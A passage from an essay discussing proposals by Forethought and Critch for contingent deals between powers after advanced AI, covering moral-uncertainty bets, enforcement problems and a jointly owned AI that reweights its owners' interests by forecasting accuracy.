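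Parties can also make deals when they are unsure how many resources there will be. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each receive either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of his units. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if they each receive 100, and she agrees to pay him 8 if they each receive 10. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob gives up 11 units on average, but his prospects improve from the equivalent of 32 guaranteed units to 35.5.

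**Deals about moral questions.** A party may value resources much more if a particular moral view is correct. Suppose Ava gives a 10% chance to a view on which resources can do 100 times as much good, while Ben's aims do not depend on it. Each will have 50 units whether or not the view is correct. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if it is correct, and Ava agrees to give Ben 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's average rises slightly, from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. E might make a similar deal with a power that has no interest in digital minds, and receive more star systems if it turns out that such minds can be happy.

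The other side's wealth limits the gain. If the two powers are equally rich, Ava can improve her position by a factor of about two at most, however much she thinks is at stake. In a large market, she could improve it by a factor of about nine by selling everything she would own in the 90% case.

Someone has to decide whether the moral view is correct, and Forethought suggests that an advanced AI could do so. The parties would choose a model from a developer they both trusted, agree on the exact question and when to ask it, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. The model could rule for either side or declare the deal void. It would have no personal ties to the parties, and its biases might be easier to audit than a human judge's.

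This seems workable for two people who trust the same company, but it is harder for rival powers, whose models already give different answers to contested political questions. As Forethought recognises, the powers would have to negotiate which model and prompt to use, so they could end up repeating their dispute over experts and definitions. A wrong ruling on a moral question would also be harder to detect than a wrong forecast, because no later event would show that it was wrong.

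### Enforcement and early commitment

Contingent deals between great powers make the usual commitment problem worse, because the side that has to honor the deal is the one that has just become strong enough to refuse. If the United States won total dominance after promising China half of everything, damage to its reputation would hardly deter it from keeping China's half. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of the paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, adds that powerful parties have often broken their promises in the past.

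Forethought considers several answers. The two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither could ever win by cheating once. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked somewhat like this, because its limits on defences kept both superpowers vulnerable to each other. But a power might build the decisive technology in secret. The sides could also hand enforcement to AI systems that would punish violations even by their own makers, or jointly build an enforcer much like the treaty bots described earlier. Each side would have to check that the other's system worked as claimed.

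A more modest deal could expire after twenty years, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty. The terms of a new deal would then favour whoever had become stronger, which is the risk the original was meant to guard against. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

Even companies and individuals, who have courts to rely on, may be unable to enforce such agreements. In most common-law countries, a person generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet. People could put money in escrow today to back their promises if governments auctioned star systems, but if governments gave every citizen a free share instead, most future wealth would be a windfall that nobody could deposit in advance.

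The other main objection is that the parties would **bind themselves before they had reflected**. The loser of a fair bet always regrets it, but the greater worry is that a party will later realize that it reasoned poorly when it signed. In the 1990s, Russia gave all its citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most sold them almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests requiring parties to show that they understand a deal, letting a later AI model cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made, and capping what anyone may stake at, say, 10% of their eventual claim.

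These deals conflict with the long reflection, because the uncertainty that makes them possible may be gone by the time it ends. As a compromise, the powers could divide ownership early and decide later how to use what they own. Forethought mentions limiting deals to ownership. That might suit two powers that both want to settle the galaxy, but it would do little for A, which cares whether anyone settles the galaxy at all, or for people outside the agreement who might later want a share.

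### A shared AI that settles bets between its owners

Two powers might agree to build one AI that acts for both of them instead of racing to build their own. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how such an AI should balance its owners' interests when they have different beliefs, know each other's beliefs, and no longer expect to persuade each other. He looks for instructions that are efficient when each owner judges them by its own beliefs.

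An obvious design for a jointly owned robot, giving each owner's utility a fixed weight, can leave both owners expecting less than they would under another design. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

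Critch proves that an efficient AI has to judge each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs, and shift weight over time towards whichever owner predicted its observations better. If the owners start with weights w₁ and w₂, and gave probabilities P₁ and P₂ to what the AI has since observed, the AI chooses the action that maximises

$$w_1 P_1\,E_1[U_1] + w_2 P_2\,E_2[U_2]$$

where E₁[U₁] is the utility that the first owner would expect from the action, given the observations. Suppose the weights start out equal, and an event occurs to which one owner gave a 90% chance and the other 30%. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the weights become 75% and 25%. If the event had not occurred, the probabilities would have been 10% and 70%, and the weights would have become 12.5% and 87.5%.

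The proof treats the AI as if it were unsure which of two worlds it was in. A different owner's beliefs are true in each world, and that owner's values are the ones to serve there. The starting weights act as the initial probabilities of the two worlds, and the AI updates them by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. If the owners have the same beliefs, every observation is equally likely in both worlds, so the weights never change.

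If each owner's satisfaction is the logarithm of its share of some resource, the AI divides the resource in proportion to the weights, so the better forecaster in the example gets 75%. Before the event, the owner that gave it a 90% chance considers this arrangement as good as a guaranteed 63% of the resource, and the other considers it as good as a guaranteed 60%. These add up to 123%, so the owners cannot both be right.

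The cake bet is also a case of spurious unanimity. If Alice and Bob agreed on the chance of a red cake, their expectations from the bet would add up to 30, compared with 40 from splitting the cake, and at least one of them would refuse. An arrangement can therefore be efficient in Critch's sense and still fail the test of shared beliefs. The best argument for accepting such an arrangement anyway is the practical one that a bet one side is bound to regret could be much better for both than an arms race. Critch and Russell want joint ownership to appeal to nations that would otherwise race to build separate systems, with less time to make them safe.

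But under this rule, a power that forecasts poorly can lose almost all its influence. After ten events like the one in the example, the better forecaster would have more than 99.99% of the weight. Good forecasts are evidence that a power understands the world, but not that its values deserve to prevail. The people a power represents may also have had no part in its predictions.

Critch lists further problems. An efficient arrangement may leave one owner worse off than no deal would, since serving one owner and ignoring the other is also efficient. Owners may also misreport their beliefs. In the logarithmic example, if the rival honestly reports 30%, an owner that believes 90% does best to claim about 77%. Compared with reporting honestly, it then loses less if the event does not occur and gets almost as much if it does. And once the AI has settled a large bet, the losing owner has to keep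 accepting the AI's decisions, although it may now get more from sabotaging the AI than from sharing it.

The owners could guarantee each of them at least, say, 20% of the weight. Both might be giving something up by their own estimates, but the loser would still have a reason to honour the agreement.
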